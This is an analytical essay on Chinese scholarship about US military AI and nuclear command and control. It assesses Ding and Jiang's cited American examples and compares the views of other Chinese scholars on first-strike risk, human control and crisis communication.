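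The study also discusses secrecy. Inspectors can count missile launchers and visit test sites, but military software can run in an ordinary data centre and change within weeks. Even an inspector with full access might not understand what a neural network would do. The study draws on the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin's point that states arm themselves against the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. If neither side can see what the other's AI does, both may prepare for the worst.

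Commercial spread and secrecy are sensible worries, but they come from the technology rather than anything specific to the United States. Chinese neural networks are as hard to inspect as American ones, and Chinese companies also want customers. These arguments make a stronger case for limits on both countries than for blaming one.

### Checking the American examples

The table gives the result of checking the six examples against the sources that Ding and Jiang cite and against later accounts.

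| Example | Does it show AI? | Does it concern nuclear command? | Is it current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Hyten's remark, 2018 | Only an opinion that AI could help | Yes | No, the new system had no settled design |
| Information-dominance experiments, 2021 | Yes | Not directly | The round is old, but the series continued |
| Upgrade of an old command network, 2013 and 2020 | No | Yes | No, a replacement is in development |
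| W88 warhead component, 2021 | No | No, it is part of a weapon | Yes |
| B-21 bomber | Only possible autonomous flight | No, it is an aircraft | Yes, it is in flight tests |
| Cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, 2020 | Yes | No, it concerns land warfare | No, it comes from one exercise |

Only General John Hyten's remark connects AI with nuclear command, and it was about the future. In April 2018, when Hyten led STRATCOM, a reporter asked him how AI would affect NC3. According to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018), he answered, "I think AI can play an important part", and immediately added that people had to be in place at critical points because "somebody has to check". The Chinese article has "will" instead of "can" and omits the second half of his answer.

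Four months later Hyten spoke in Omaha, at the same conference series that General Cotton addressed in 2024. The secretary of defense had assigned him to define the future command system. He told the audience that the existing structure dated back to the 1960s and that its buried copper cable would eventually fail. When he raised the question of whether the country should lay thousands more miles of it, he said, "I don't know what the answer is" (Hyten 2018, *USSTRATCOM at DoDIIS Worldwide Conference*). The commander was still unsure about the cables, so he cannot have been describing a settled plan for AI.

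Oddly, the authors relied on Hyten rather than Cotton, who had said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing AI tools for decision support. They were still working on the article after that speech, since they cite a Chinese foreign ministry statement from November 17. Cotton's remarks would have served them better because they were recent and described work under way. The omission doesn't look like an effort to hide the promise of human control, which the authors discuss elsewhere. Perhaps they didn't come across the speech.

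The Global Information Dominance Experiments are stronger evidence. The third took place from July 8 to 15, 2021, and involved all 11 US combatant commands, including STRATCOM. The main scenario was a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. Machine learning alerted staff to changes in existing data, such as the number of cars in a parking lot, and staff could then direct a satellite to look more closely.

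Ding and Jiang say that the experiment included predictions about submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. They cite a report by Michael Evans in *The Times* of London. In the version on his own site, *US artificial intelligence experiment to predict enemy's next move* (2021), Evans quoted General Glen VanHerck, who ran the experiment, as saying that a machine could tell whether a submarine was about to leave or a missile was about to launch. VanHerck did not mention nuclear warheads there, so Ding and Jiang seem to have inferred that detail.

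A Chinese reader could reasonably infer this. VanHerck also commanded NORAD, which warns of missile attack, and he wanted the extra time to help him prepare options for the president. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that the experiments explored ways to put competitors' space-based and land-based capabilities at risk. But VanHerck said that "machines aren't making decisions", according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). Much of the experiment is classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), so outsiders cannot rule out a nuclear component. The series was still running in 2023, when the Pentagon's digital and AI office held the sixth round, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

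The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) is the reverse case, because its nuclear role is certain but the AI is absent. This old network carries emergency messages to missile and bomber forces. The study cites a 2013 notice of a $6.1 million contract for new data storage and memory, reported in Airforce Technology's *SACCS system*. Its other source is Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, which announced a new building in 2020 for the network, whose central IBM computer had been running for more than 40 years. Neither notice mentions AI. The study does not explicitly say that the upgrade included AI, but discusses it in a paragraph about AI's growing role in NC3.

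Later work on SACCS has also been about old hardware and security. The Washington Times (2019) reported that solid-state storage had replaced the network's 8-inch floppy disks. The Air Force is now developing a successor that uses internet protocol, according to HigherGov's budget summary, *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*. The summary does not mention AI either. In 2019, an officer responsible for the old network said that nobody can hack something without an IP address. The successor will lose that protection, so critics looking for a new danger here have more reason to study cybersecurity than AI.

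The study describes a component of the W88 submarine missile warhead that checks for the right code and environmental signals and also times the explosion more precisely. Sandia Lab News' *With redesigned ‘brains,’ W88 nuclear warhead reaches milestone* (2021) quotes a manager calling the part "the brains of the warhead", which may be why it was included in a study of AI. The part contains radar and safety equipment and does not advise anyone on whether to launch. Sandia's engineers used advanced algorithms to help test the design, but this does not mean the warhead contains AI.

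The W88 does support the study's deeper concern about a first strike. The new fuze adjusts the height of the explosion if the warhead is slightly off course, which gives the warhead a better chance of destroying a missile silo. The Center for Public Integrity cites an estimate by the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that such fuzes roughly doubled the destructive power of the US submarine fleet. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that, by the official definition, an alteration of this kind does not change what a weapon can do, but a Chinese planner would be unwise to rely on that definition. Still, the danger comes from sensors and accuracy, and the fuze would be just as threatening if AI did not exist.

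The B-21 is a new American bomber that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Ding and Jiang say that the Air Force plans crewed and uncrewed versions, and that a nuclear strike by the uncrewed one cannot be ruled out. In April 2026 the bomber was still in flight tests and entering low-rate production, and Gebara did not mention an uncrewed version. An uncrewed bomber could still need a president's order for a nuclear strike, as ballistic missiles do, so the lack of a crew does not imply that a machine makes the decision.

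The cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds comes from Project Convergence, a 2020 US Army exercise. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* describes how Army personnel and Carnegie Mellon University staff connected drones, vehicles and guns, and how software recommended which weapon to fire. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), the 20 seconds ran from collecting sensor data to giving the order to engage a target, and the result depended on network quality. Janes (2020) calls the reduction one of the exercise's ultimate goals. The reduction was unrelated to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Chinese article uses it to help explain why nuclear commanders would give way to machines.

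The study's footnotes contain better material. The study describes Pathfinder, NORAD's machine-learning tool, as a part of missile defence that can detect small drones. But NORAD also warns of missile attack, which makes Pathfinder much more relevant to nuclear decisions than a new storage device for SACCS. The study also cites a 2018 Reuters report about a secret Pentagon program that used AI to find hidden nuclear missiles, but covers it in only a couple of sentences. A study built around these two examples would have made the narrower claim that American AI is improving warning and the search for an opponent's missiles, and would have been much harder to dismiss.

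### Advice to Beijing

In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), Ding and Jiang recommend that China improve its own ability to fight with AI, promote international rules and work with the United States. The English abstract calls the first "intelligence warfare", which makes it sound like spying, but the Chinese term, 智能化作战, means combat that uses AI.

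The most surprising advice is that China should upgrade its early-warning and command systems. The authors say this would give leaders more time to decide and more accurate information. They would then be less likely to act on a hurried judgment, bad data or a technical fault, which would improve crisis stability. Cotton gave much the same reasons for wanting AI at STRATCOM.

The study's advice fits some parts of its diagnosis better than others. Better Chinese warning makes sense if the main danger is that China could lose its ability to retaliate. A country that sees an attack coming can move or protect its forces, so its opponent gains less by striking first. The same technology can be more threatening when the United States has it, because the United States has the larger arsenal and does not promise to avoid using nuclear weapons first.

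If the danger is that people trust machines too much, the study's advice fits badly, because Chinese officers would also face time pressure, scarce training data and false signals. The study calls for strict human supervision of nuclear AI, which would help, but it also argues that an American promise of human control will fail under pressure. It does not explain why a Chinese promise would hold, or why AI would give leaders in Beijing more time to decide but leaders in Washington less.

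Their proposals for international rules are more consistent, though they openly hope these rules will restrain the American pursuit of "absolute military advantage". They want human operators to verify and approve every critical decision about nuclear weapons, which would go further than the Lima sentence. They also want rules for training operators, research into making AI easier to understand, and a role for companies in writing regulations.

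For talks with Washington, they start from the Lima commitment and suggest several layers of human supervision over any launch decision. The two countries could also agree on strict testing, better hotlines and advance notice of sensitive military activities. They also propose that each country promise not to launch adversarial attacks on the other's AI systems for nuclear weapons. They seem to accept that China will have such systems too, since the promise would be useful only if both countries had them.

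They also suggest that China could urge all nuclear states to give up launch on warning, the practice of firing before an enemy's missiles land. This would make false alarms much less dangerous, because leaders could wait to see whether any explosion followed. But Gebara told Congress that China itself is shifting towards launch on warning. This is an American claim, and China's 2025 white paper does not settle whether it is true. If it is, the extra time promised in the study would last only until the missiles were due to land.

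## Other Chinese studies of US military AI

Ding and Jiang are unusual in writing about American nuclear forces. Other Chinese authors who study US military AI mostly write about conventional war, and some discuss nuclear weapons only near the end. No known passage in their work mentions General Cotton, STRATCOM or the rebuilding of NC3. Their work still shows whether the case against the United States has support in China beyond one article. They disagree about whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines, and much of the case depends on whether it can.

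### Liu and Li on American military strategy

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) published *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The Trend towards AI in US Military Strategy and Its Effects") in *Global Review*, which published Ding and Jiang's article a year later. Liu is a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, and Li is a doctoral student there. The article is an interim result of a Ministry of Education project on modernizing China's national security system. Liu and Li argue that Washington has been reshaping its military strategy around AI since 2017 to prevail over other major powers, with China as the main competitor.

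Liu and Li support their account of the motive well, mostly by quoting American documents. The 2017 National Security Strategy called for overwhelming superiority. The 2018 defence strategy warned that the American military edge was eroding, and a 2022 strategy document called for US forces to gain advantages while limiting those of competitors. Cotton's October 2024 speech in Omaha was no more open about the aim than these documents. Liu and Li are less careful when they measure the American lead. They rely on Global Firepower, a website that ranks armies, to show that Russia and China are close behind.

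They describe American programmes at length. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced more than $2 billion for AI in 2018, spread over more than 50 projects. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke of more than 600 AI projects in his department. They also describe the offices that coordinate this work, the plan to connect the sensors and units of all the services, and a partnership with allies to build compatible systems. They cite a record research budget of $130.1 billion for fiscal year 2023 as a sign of rising spending on AI, but that figure covers all of the Pentagon's research and development.

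None of these programmes belongs to the nuclear forces. The paper mentions nuclear modernization once, in its list of fields in which the United States is improving its military. Its examples of precision strikes are the drone that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and the weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine. The paper does not discuss what the same methods could do to Chinese missiles, although a strike on a mobile missile launcher requires good tracking and fast targeting.

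Liu and Li also leave out the American promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The Pentagon published it in the same volume as the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which they cite several times. They do describe other American safeguards, including a 2022 plan for responsible military AI and President Biden's 2023 executive order. They present the US political declaration on military AI as a way for Washington and its allies to control international rules.

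Liu and Li connect military AI to nuclear danger in one paragraph. They start from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked, and say military AI may break this balance. An attacker might use autonomous weapons for an untraceable surprise first strike, and deterrence does not work on an attacker who expects to stay unknown. New technology would also make existing weapons deadlier and create new ways to attack, and the difficulty of tracing attacks would encourage more hostile acts. Each power would also have to race for the technological lead, because the leader may win everything, and events could slip out of control.

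Untraceable attacks are a real problem with malware or a few small drones. They are much less plausible on the scale needed to disarm China, because very few countries could attempt one and Beijing would immediately suspect the United States. Ding and Jiang's fear that China would have too few missiles left to retaliate is much more closely connected to the programmes Liu and Li describe, because the number of surviving missiles depends on what American sensors can find.

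The idea that the leader wins everything is also hard to reconcile with the next part of the article, where Liu and Li say that AI can help the weaker side. They point to Ukraine, which used drones and facial recognition against a stronger Russian army. If they are right, an American lead in AI should worry China less. They could reply that holding off an invasion is different from protecting missiles against a first strike, but they do not discuss the difference.

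Liu and Li take their article's direct warning about nuclear war from a 2023 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They cite it for the view that US–China rivalry and fast progress in AI together raise the risk of armed conflict or nuclear war. The report was about the relationship between the two countries, so it gives little support to the idea that one of them is the source of the danger.

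Their most direct criticism of Washington is that its turn to AI will "intensify strategic competition between great powers" and weaken nuclear deterrence. They thus treat the United States as a source of nuclear danger, but not as the main one, since they don't compare it with other countries. They also spread the responsibility in their explanation. In a world without a central authority, they write, major powers cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they assume the worst and arm themselves. This security dilemma would work the same way if China had moved first.

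Liu and Li's advice to Beijing is correspondingly mild. They want China to talk to the United States and avoid being drawn into an arms race, while building up its AI industry and modernizing its national security system in case talks fail. They welcomed the April 2024 agreement to hold AI talks in Geneva. They make no recommendations for China's nuclear forces, whereas Ding and Jiang want better early warning and command systems.

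### Zhang Gaosheng on nuclear command, and Yang Nan

An article on AI in NC3 that Zhang Gaosheng published in The Paper on April 11, 2025, came closer to the subject of Cotton's remarks. Zhang is a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. Alex Lewis Richter discusses the article in two sentences of a survey of Chinese writing on nuclear AI for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. According to Richter, Zhang identified several ways that adding AI to NC3 will raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The dangers include miscalculation, weaknesses in the systems and unintended escalation.

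In Richter's two-sentence summary of Zhang, the danger comes from putting AI into nuclear command, whichever country does it. Richter mentions no American programme that Zhang criticized and no advice to Beijing, though a summary this short could easily omit both. The summary supports reading Zhang as warning about a technology, so it would be a mistake to count Zhang among those who hold Washington mainly responsible. Richter then turns directly to how China itself plans to use AI in its nuclear forces.

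Yang Nan's article on the US military AI posture appeared later in 2025, in issue 8 of *Contemporary International Relations*, a journal from a state think tank in Beijing. Richter's survey does not cover it. Yang's views on the nuclear risk and who is to blame for it are not established, so the article cannot be used as evidence for or against the claim about the United States.

### "Unilaterally assured destruction" in the military press

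Xu Lin and co-authors published an article in the *PLA Daily* on July 20, 2021, about AI as a key variable for strategic stability. In its main scenario, as reported in Richter's survey for the Jamestown Foundation, swarms of drones get through several layers of air defence and strike first, threatening China's ability to answer a nuclear attack. The attacker achieves "unilaterally assured destruction", which reverses the Cold War idea that neither side could destroy the other and survive. Xu and co-authors also warned about poisoned data, where an opponent shows or hides information to mislead a country's AI.

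Richter describes the attacker only as an adversary. The scenario does not depend on any named American weapon or statement, though a Chinese officer would naturally think of the United States. Richter also reports no recommendations from the article. The warning about poisoned data applies to any military that uses AI to assess threats, including China's.

The phrase appeared again the next year in a *Global Review* article by Zhang Dongdong. Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute translated the passage in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a collection of Chinese views. According to their translation, Zhang thought that advanced AI would greatly improve a country's ability to disarm a nuclear opponent with conventional weapons. Some countries would seek this ability even if they did not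 intend to strike first, perhaps only to bargain with it. That makes American intentions almost irrelevant, because a peaceful government could still build forces that leave China feeling defenceless.

An earlier commentary in the same newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), published on May 7 of that year, blamed rivalry. It compared the contest over military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. It argued that no major power dares to fall behind, so all of them will take risks with unreliable systems. The commentary describes a hypothetical, fully automated battlefield where AI quickly selects targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers. The other side would then have less time to react and would be more tempted to strike first.

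The military's leading newspaper published two different warnings within 15 months. In the 2020 scenario, all the major powers frighten one another into acting too soon, while in the 2021 scenario, China loses its deterrent to a stronger attacker. Only the 2021 scenario would give Beijing much reason to single out the United States.

### Can AI find the missiles and submarines?

Chinese authors disagree about whether the 2021 scenario is realistic. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing argued in the *Journal of Intelligence* that it is, or soon will be. In the passages that Su and Yuan translate, the three say that technologically advanced countries can detect, identify, track and destroy mobile and hidden launchers, and that AI will make them better at it. A country with this ability might hope to eliminate its opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike, which would destroy the value of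 deterrence.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) reach the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War*, published in a Peking University journal. Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University. They accept that AI will make conventional forces more effective by improving individual weapons, lowering the cost of unmanned ones and speeding up decisions. But they say this does not affect strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence. They even expect stronger conventional deterrence to help preserve the fragile balance between major powers.

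They argue that AI could in theory improve the search for another country's nuclear weapons, but that the task is much harder in practice. Even a real improvement, they say, would not fundamentally change how many weapons survive an attack, and AI would do little to stop the surviving weapons from getting through missile defences. Richter, citing the journal they wrote in, adds the physical reasons. Drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against hardened silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Launchers can hide in mountain caves, and nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to search the open ocean.

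Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting took a position between the two in 2022. They agreed that enough weapons would survive for retaliation, so no major power has a reason to launch a nuclear attack first. But they thought AI could endanger stability, because false or manipulated signals might mislead a government and faster systems would leave it less time to notice. On this view, bad information is a greater worry than American tracking software, and it could mislead any nuclear power.

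The answer partly depends on how many weapons a country has. Jia and Wang wrote about major powers in general, including the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger than China's. A search that makes little difference to a large force could be dangerous to a small one. According to Richter, a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing made this argument about submarines in December 2024. China has six missile submarines to the United States' 14, and China's perform worse than those of other nuclear powers, so losing even one or two would matter more.

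The physical limits on drones have changed less since 2020 than the software has. Jia and Wang described the AI of the time as specific uses of neural networks that process data by explicit rules, and their confidence that it could not find launchers may no longer be justified. But China's arsenal has also grown, so an attacker would have more to find. Neither side in the Chinese debate estimates how many launchers or submarines AI would help to locate, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

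Underwater drones could also work in China's favour. According to Richter, Chinese analysts have noted that China could build them cheaply in large numbers and place them at narrow passages that missile submarines have to use. Once they found a submarine, the drones could follow it and keep it out of certain areas. An American strategist reading this would worry about US submarines much as Chinese authors worry about their own.

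If Jia and Wang are right, Ding and Jiang's argument about a first strike is much weaker, whatever Washington intends. American AI could still cause a nuclear crisis through error, but it would not give a president a good reason to attack. If Chen, Ge and Song are right, the danger can arise without AI in nuclear command, and the promise to keep a human in the loop does not reduce it.

### Had AI entered nuclear forces by 2022?

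Ding and Jiang say that AI is spreading into every part of American nuclear operations. By contrast, Han Hongtao wrote in *National Defence Technology* in August 2022 that the main nuclear states had not yet promoted explicit uses of AI in their nuclear combat systems, although they might do so in future for anything from early warning to missile defence (translation by Su and Yuan). Su and Yuan report a consensus among Chinese experts that there was no clear sign that nuclear states intended to apply AI to their nuclear weapons.

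Most of Ding and Jiang's main American examples date from 2018 to 2021, before Han wrote, so new events cannot explain why their account differs from Han's. They seem to have counted projects related to the nuclear forces that Han would have excluded because none put AI inside nuclear command.

The consensus had limits. Chen, Ge and Song wrote in 2021 that many countries had already automated parts of their nuclear warning, command and missile targeting. Their statement does not contradict Han's, because automation includes the rule-based programs that have sorted missile warnings for decades. Counting every automated system as AI would greatly overstate the amount of AI in the American forces, and probably in the Chinese ones too.

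Richter's survey for the Jamestown Foundation could make Ding and Jiang's view seem more widely shared than it is. Richter writes that "Chinese analysts" see American decisions to put AI into parts of NC3 as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. The reference for this passage is a March 2025 publication of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, whose website hosts *Global Review*, and is almost certainly Ding and Jiang's article. So "Chinese analysts" refers to two people, and citing both the survey and the article for this view would count one source twice.

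### The United States as a model

Many Chinese specialists study American military AI in order to copy it. Su and Yuan found that Chinese authors give the United States particular attention as a model to follow, and that military institutes concentrate on how the major powers use AI in command and decision-making. For example, in a 2022 article about the US Army, Wang Yuanhang complained that China's army had developed command systems separately, without an effective common plan, and recommended learning from DARPA.

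Wang also described Deep Green, an American project named after the chess computer Deep Blue. It was meant to predict an opponent's next moves and produce several plans, so that the commander could choose one without worrying about the details. It would take over much of staff officers' calculation and greatly shorten decision time. Wang saw it as one sign of where command systems were heading. Ding and Jiang fear this kind of software because a commander who does not know the details of a plan has little basis for rejecting it.

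The two attitudes are compatible, since a country may copy a weapon out of fear of it. Qin Hao gave a reason in 2021, writing that Washington believes a country that falls behind in AI will suffer blackmail and surprise attack from the leader. But Chinese interest in copying these systems weakens the suggestion that they are dangerous because they are American. If Chinese specialists had thought decision-support software was bound to cause disaster, they would have had good reason to let the United States adopt it alone.

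### Intentions, technology or rivalry

Chinese writers who blame American intentions usually write about hegemony and seldom about nuclear command. The strongest criticism in the material that Su and Yuan collected comes from Wang Meili and Du Chenjie, who argued in 2021 that the United States takes part in talks on autonomous weapons partly to gain time to build an absolute competitive advantage. They also said it wants to keep such weapons from anyone who might threaten its security and global dominance. A Chinese official who shared their view would have distrusted the US request in May 2024 for a promise of human control, even while agreeing with the principle.

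Luo Xi argued in 2019 that the danger comes from the technological gap between countries. Autonomous systems combined with cyberweapons could attack an opponent's warheads and command systems while helping the attacker avoid retaliation. This would give more technologically advanced countries a large advantage in striking first. The argument applies to the United States as long as it leads in AI, and would apply equally to China if China overtook it.

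Jiang Tianjiao, who wrote the 2025 study with Ding, has since given the clearest statement that countries are to blame rather than technology. In a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Jiang (2026) discusses the Chinese government's November 2025 white paper, in which the government wrote that better missile defences and the fast growth of military uses of space, cyberspace and AI were bringing new shocks to strategic stability. Jiang adds that Beijing blames "the unilateralism of specific countries" for making the threats worse, rather than the technologies themselves.

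Jiang thus states a connection between countries' conduct and AI that the white paper left readers to infer. Because Jiang has studied the subject closely, this is useful evidence of how informed Chinese readers understand the document. But it is one academic's interpretation, and Jiang refers to "specific countries" without naming the United States. It also fits only part of what Jiang and Ding argued a year earlier, since their worries about secrecy and commercial spread would remain even if the United States gave up unilateralism.

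## Chinese experts who treat the danger as shared

A group of scholars around Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, blames Washington less than the Shanghai study does. They describe military AI as a danger that China and the United States both create and would have to manage together. They still criticise American export controls and American talk of winning a race. Several of them meet Americans in unofficial talks, so their milder tone could reflect politeness as well as conviction.

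Their fullest statement is a collection of five essays dated June 2026, which the centre published in Chinese and in English (Xiao, Sun and colleagues 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In the opening essay, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, warns that governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for a hostile act, because AI systems are becoming more autonomous and harder to understand. Xiao says both countries are responsible for reducing the risk, but asks only Washington for a "shift in mindset".

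### Sun Chenghao on AI inside nuclear command

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, wrote the essay that deals most directly with NC3. The centre first released it separately in May as Sun (2026), *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and says both countries should also consider the possible benefits of combining AI with nuclear systems.

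The essay does not name these benefits or explain why a ban would fail, but Sun says that nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness in the near term and that verification is difficult. A ban that neither country could check would leave each suspecting the other of cheating.

Anyone who accepts this view can object to particular uses of STRATCOM's decision-support tools, but not merely to their development. The same objections would apply to a Chinese system used the same way. Ding and Jiang, by contrast, treat the spread of AI into American nuclear forces as a danger in itself.

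Sun proposes bringing other nuclear powers into the Lima commitment to human control over nuclear use, and names Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France already promise more than the commitment requires, so the main gain would be Russia's agreement. Sun also suggests that Beijing and Washington promote a joint statement at the UN. The essay does not mention the General Assembly's resolution of December 2025, which neither country supported. A joint statement would probably need narrower wording than that resolution.

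The principle could also cover other powerful weapons. The English text refers loosely to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", while the Chinese text specifies conventional strategic weapons with great destructive power. The Chinese wording comes closer to a long-standing Chinese fear of losing nuclear missiles to a conventional attack. Extended to these weapons, the principle would require a person to decide on such an attack but would not prevent one.

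Sun's most useful proposal is to divide nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps of deployment and decision, and to look for the risks at each step. For a missile warning, analysts could ask what happens if software misreads a heat signature, merges satellite and radar data too early, or leaves a good option off the president's list. Each fault needs a different safeguard, and the Lima sentence provides none.

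A thorough assessment would need the kind of information that Sun expects both governments to withhold. Sun advises them not to rush into substantive military talks and to let scholars, think tanks and retired officers continue the discussion. These people could study a hypothetical command system and find errors that any real one might make, but they could not tell either government whether the other had fixed those errors.

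In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint piece by American and Chinese scholars, Sun says more specifically that nuclear command must keep a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person on the loop supervises the system and can step in, but the system can act without approval. A rule that allowed this in nuclear command would be looser than the 2022 US commitment.

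Sun also thinks that some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually operate without constant human control because they do not directly cause deaths. But surveillance informs nuclear decisions. A program that tracked mobile missile launchers without supervision could meet Sun's standard and still threaten China's ability to retaliate.

Sun shares Ding and Jiang's main doubt about the quality of human control. Sun writes that in many systems that nominally keep a person in charge, the person's role shrinks to formal approval or "symbolic oversight". One remedy would be to regularly record cases in which an AI system's decisions differed sharply from what its operators expected, such as when a missile defence system failed to recognize an incoming threat. Sun criticizes military AI in general and does not single out American systems.

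### Qi Haotian on two ambitious powers

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, wrote the collection's essay on military AI. Liu and Li explained the rivalry as a security dilemma between states that fear each other. Qi rejects that description and argues that neither China nor the United States is satisfied with the current situation, and that both hope new technology will change it in their favour. Qi thinks this could do more harm than a security dilemma.

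The Chinese scholar Qi cites Beijing's promise not to engage in an AI arms race and American signals of restraint, but says that neither country will in practice accept looking weak. Each country's new deployments put pressure on the other to match them, and both could lose their security even if they win the race.

Qi also describes a first-strike danger that Ding and Jiang left out. The weaker state, doubting that its weapons would survive an attack, could have to choose between using them and losing them. Qi does not name the weaker state, but given the size of the two arsenals it would be China. As a further protection, Qi suggests a no-first-use principle or a mutual promise. Either would require more of Washington than of Beijing.

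Qi writes that AI is "nested" (嵌套) throughout systems of people and machines, so a leader might rely too heavily on an AI system's advice, or on an agency or adviser that had used AI without the leader's knowledge. General Cotton raised the same problem in Omaha when he spoke of the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions.

Qi's *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism," 2025), an earlier article in a Chinese academic journal, suggests why this would make cooperation difficult. It sorts countries' relations over AI by how much harm a use of AI could do and how easily people could identify the danger.

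| | Danger easier to identify | Danger harder to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Greater harm | Limited cooperation to prevent accidents | Rivalry and arms racing |
| Less harm | Joint development | Cautious separation |

Qi placed AI in nuclear weapons among the dangers so obvious that even rivals have reason to cooperate, and gave the Lima statement as an example. But the article also lists decision-support systems among the dangers that are hard to identify, and names command and decision-making as a field prone to rivalry. Nuclear decision support therefore belongs with both the obvious dangers and the hard-to-identify ones. The two governments could quite easily agree that no machine should launch a missile and still compete over the software that helps a leader decide whether to launch one, which fits their behaviour so far.

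In 2026, Qi proposed a contact channel with a deliberately narrow purpose. The two sides would first use it to establish whether a dangerous anomaly linked to AI was real and, if so, whether it was confined to one place, a partial loss of function, disguised as something else, or still spreading. They would exchange a short standard message giving the time of the incident, the parts of the system affected, their initial confidence about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it. They would not use the channel to settle a crisis or assign blame.

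If a software fault suddenly turned American drones towards the Chinese coast, a message saying when the fault began and that operators were recalling the aircraft could keep Chinese commanders from treating the incident as an attack. The two sides could discuss blame later.

The channel would be less useful once a warning system reported incoming missiles, because leaders would have only minutes to react. In the same collection, Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre recalls that an important letter from Nikita Khrushchev to President Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to decode during the Cuban missile crisis. Dong argues that the Moscow–Washington hotline, agreed the following year, later gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react. The sender might also be lying, or might not want to admit that an important system had failed. Qi accepts that awareness of shared risk will not by itself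 overcome mutual suspicion.

The United States and China could discuss the proposal over the line of communication for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, after Qi wrote.

Qi says that Chinese positions on rules do not fundamentally conflict "in spirit" with American principles of responsible AI. Both call for safety, human responsibility and compliance with international law. Qi's reading is friendlier than that of Liu and Li, who distrusted the US political declaration on military AI.

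The claim is fair but limited, because the documents Qi compares serve different purposes. The American ones include a Pentagon directive on how the US armed forces must review and approve autonomous weapons. The Chinese ones Qi cites are diplomatic texts on what all countries should do. A Chinese military rule with the same function as the directive may exist, but Qi does not cite one.

### The 2018 Tsinghua report

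Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng had already described AI as both a danger and a possible help in 2018, in a Chinese-language report that the centre lists in English as *Uncertainties* (2020). On the hopeful side, they argued that better reconnaissance can steady relations between rivals who distrust each other. According to Saalman's summary, they also thought AI could help inspectors supervise and verify nuclear facilities during disarmament.

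A government that can see its rival's missiles sitting idle has less reason to fear a surprise attack, but it also knows where to aim. Chen and Zhu recorded Chinese and Russian concern that American technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten the two countries' ability to retaliate. Unmanned weapons that could approach unseen might also make an attack look less risky, which would put leaders under more pressure to strike first.

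Whether reconnaissance steadies a relationship therefore depends largely on whether the missiles it finds can survive an attack. Chen and Zhu, for example, said that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable", because a country can strengthen its silos to withstand a first strike. An opponent may then know exactly where a silo is and still be unable to destroy it. A mobile launcher has no such protection and depends on staying hidden, so reconnaissance that would be tolerable for China's silos could be very threatening to its mobile launchers.

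Chen and Zhu suggested other defences, including attacks on the enemy's detection equipment, deception, and data designed to fool its AI. These could hide China's forces but would also leave the United States less sure of what it was seeing. They acknowledged that such measures could intensify the security dilemma and cause accidental escalation. An arms race could also push countries into deploying unsafe AI. Their report contains most of the Shanghai study's later argument about a first strike, but not its claim that American pursuit of hegemony is the cause.

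### Li Bin on what experts overlook

Another Chinese essay in this group, *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, appeared on the Brookings website. It says that security experts in both countries are "always highly sensitive" to changes on the other side and less sensitive to changes on their own. The author is almost certainly Li Bin, the arms-control scholar whose work on perceived threats Ding and Jiang cite, because the essay counts "myself" among the technical experts on strategic stability and the supporting footnote cites Li's 2006 textbook.

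Li's observation helps explain why Chinese authors worry so much about American programmes and so little about Chinese ones. It also applies to American officials, who cite Chinese anti-satellite weapons as a reason to rebuild NC3 but say much less about how American sensors affect China.

The essay is also an example of the habit it describes. Li presents the growth of China's arsenal as generally good for stability because it helps China keep the ability to retaliate. Li says some American experts object because they are used to superiority, but does not consider how a much larger Chinese force might look to an American planner who also has to deter Russia.

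Li is as critical of missile defence and the search for Chinese submarines and mobile missiles as any author in the Shanghai or military literature. Li shares Ding and Jiang's fear that American interceptors could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. Chinese scholars see a contradiction between American offers to discuss strategic stability and projects such as the Golden Dome missile shield.

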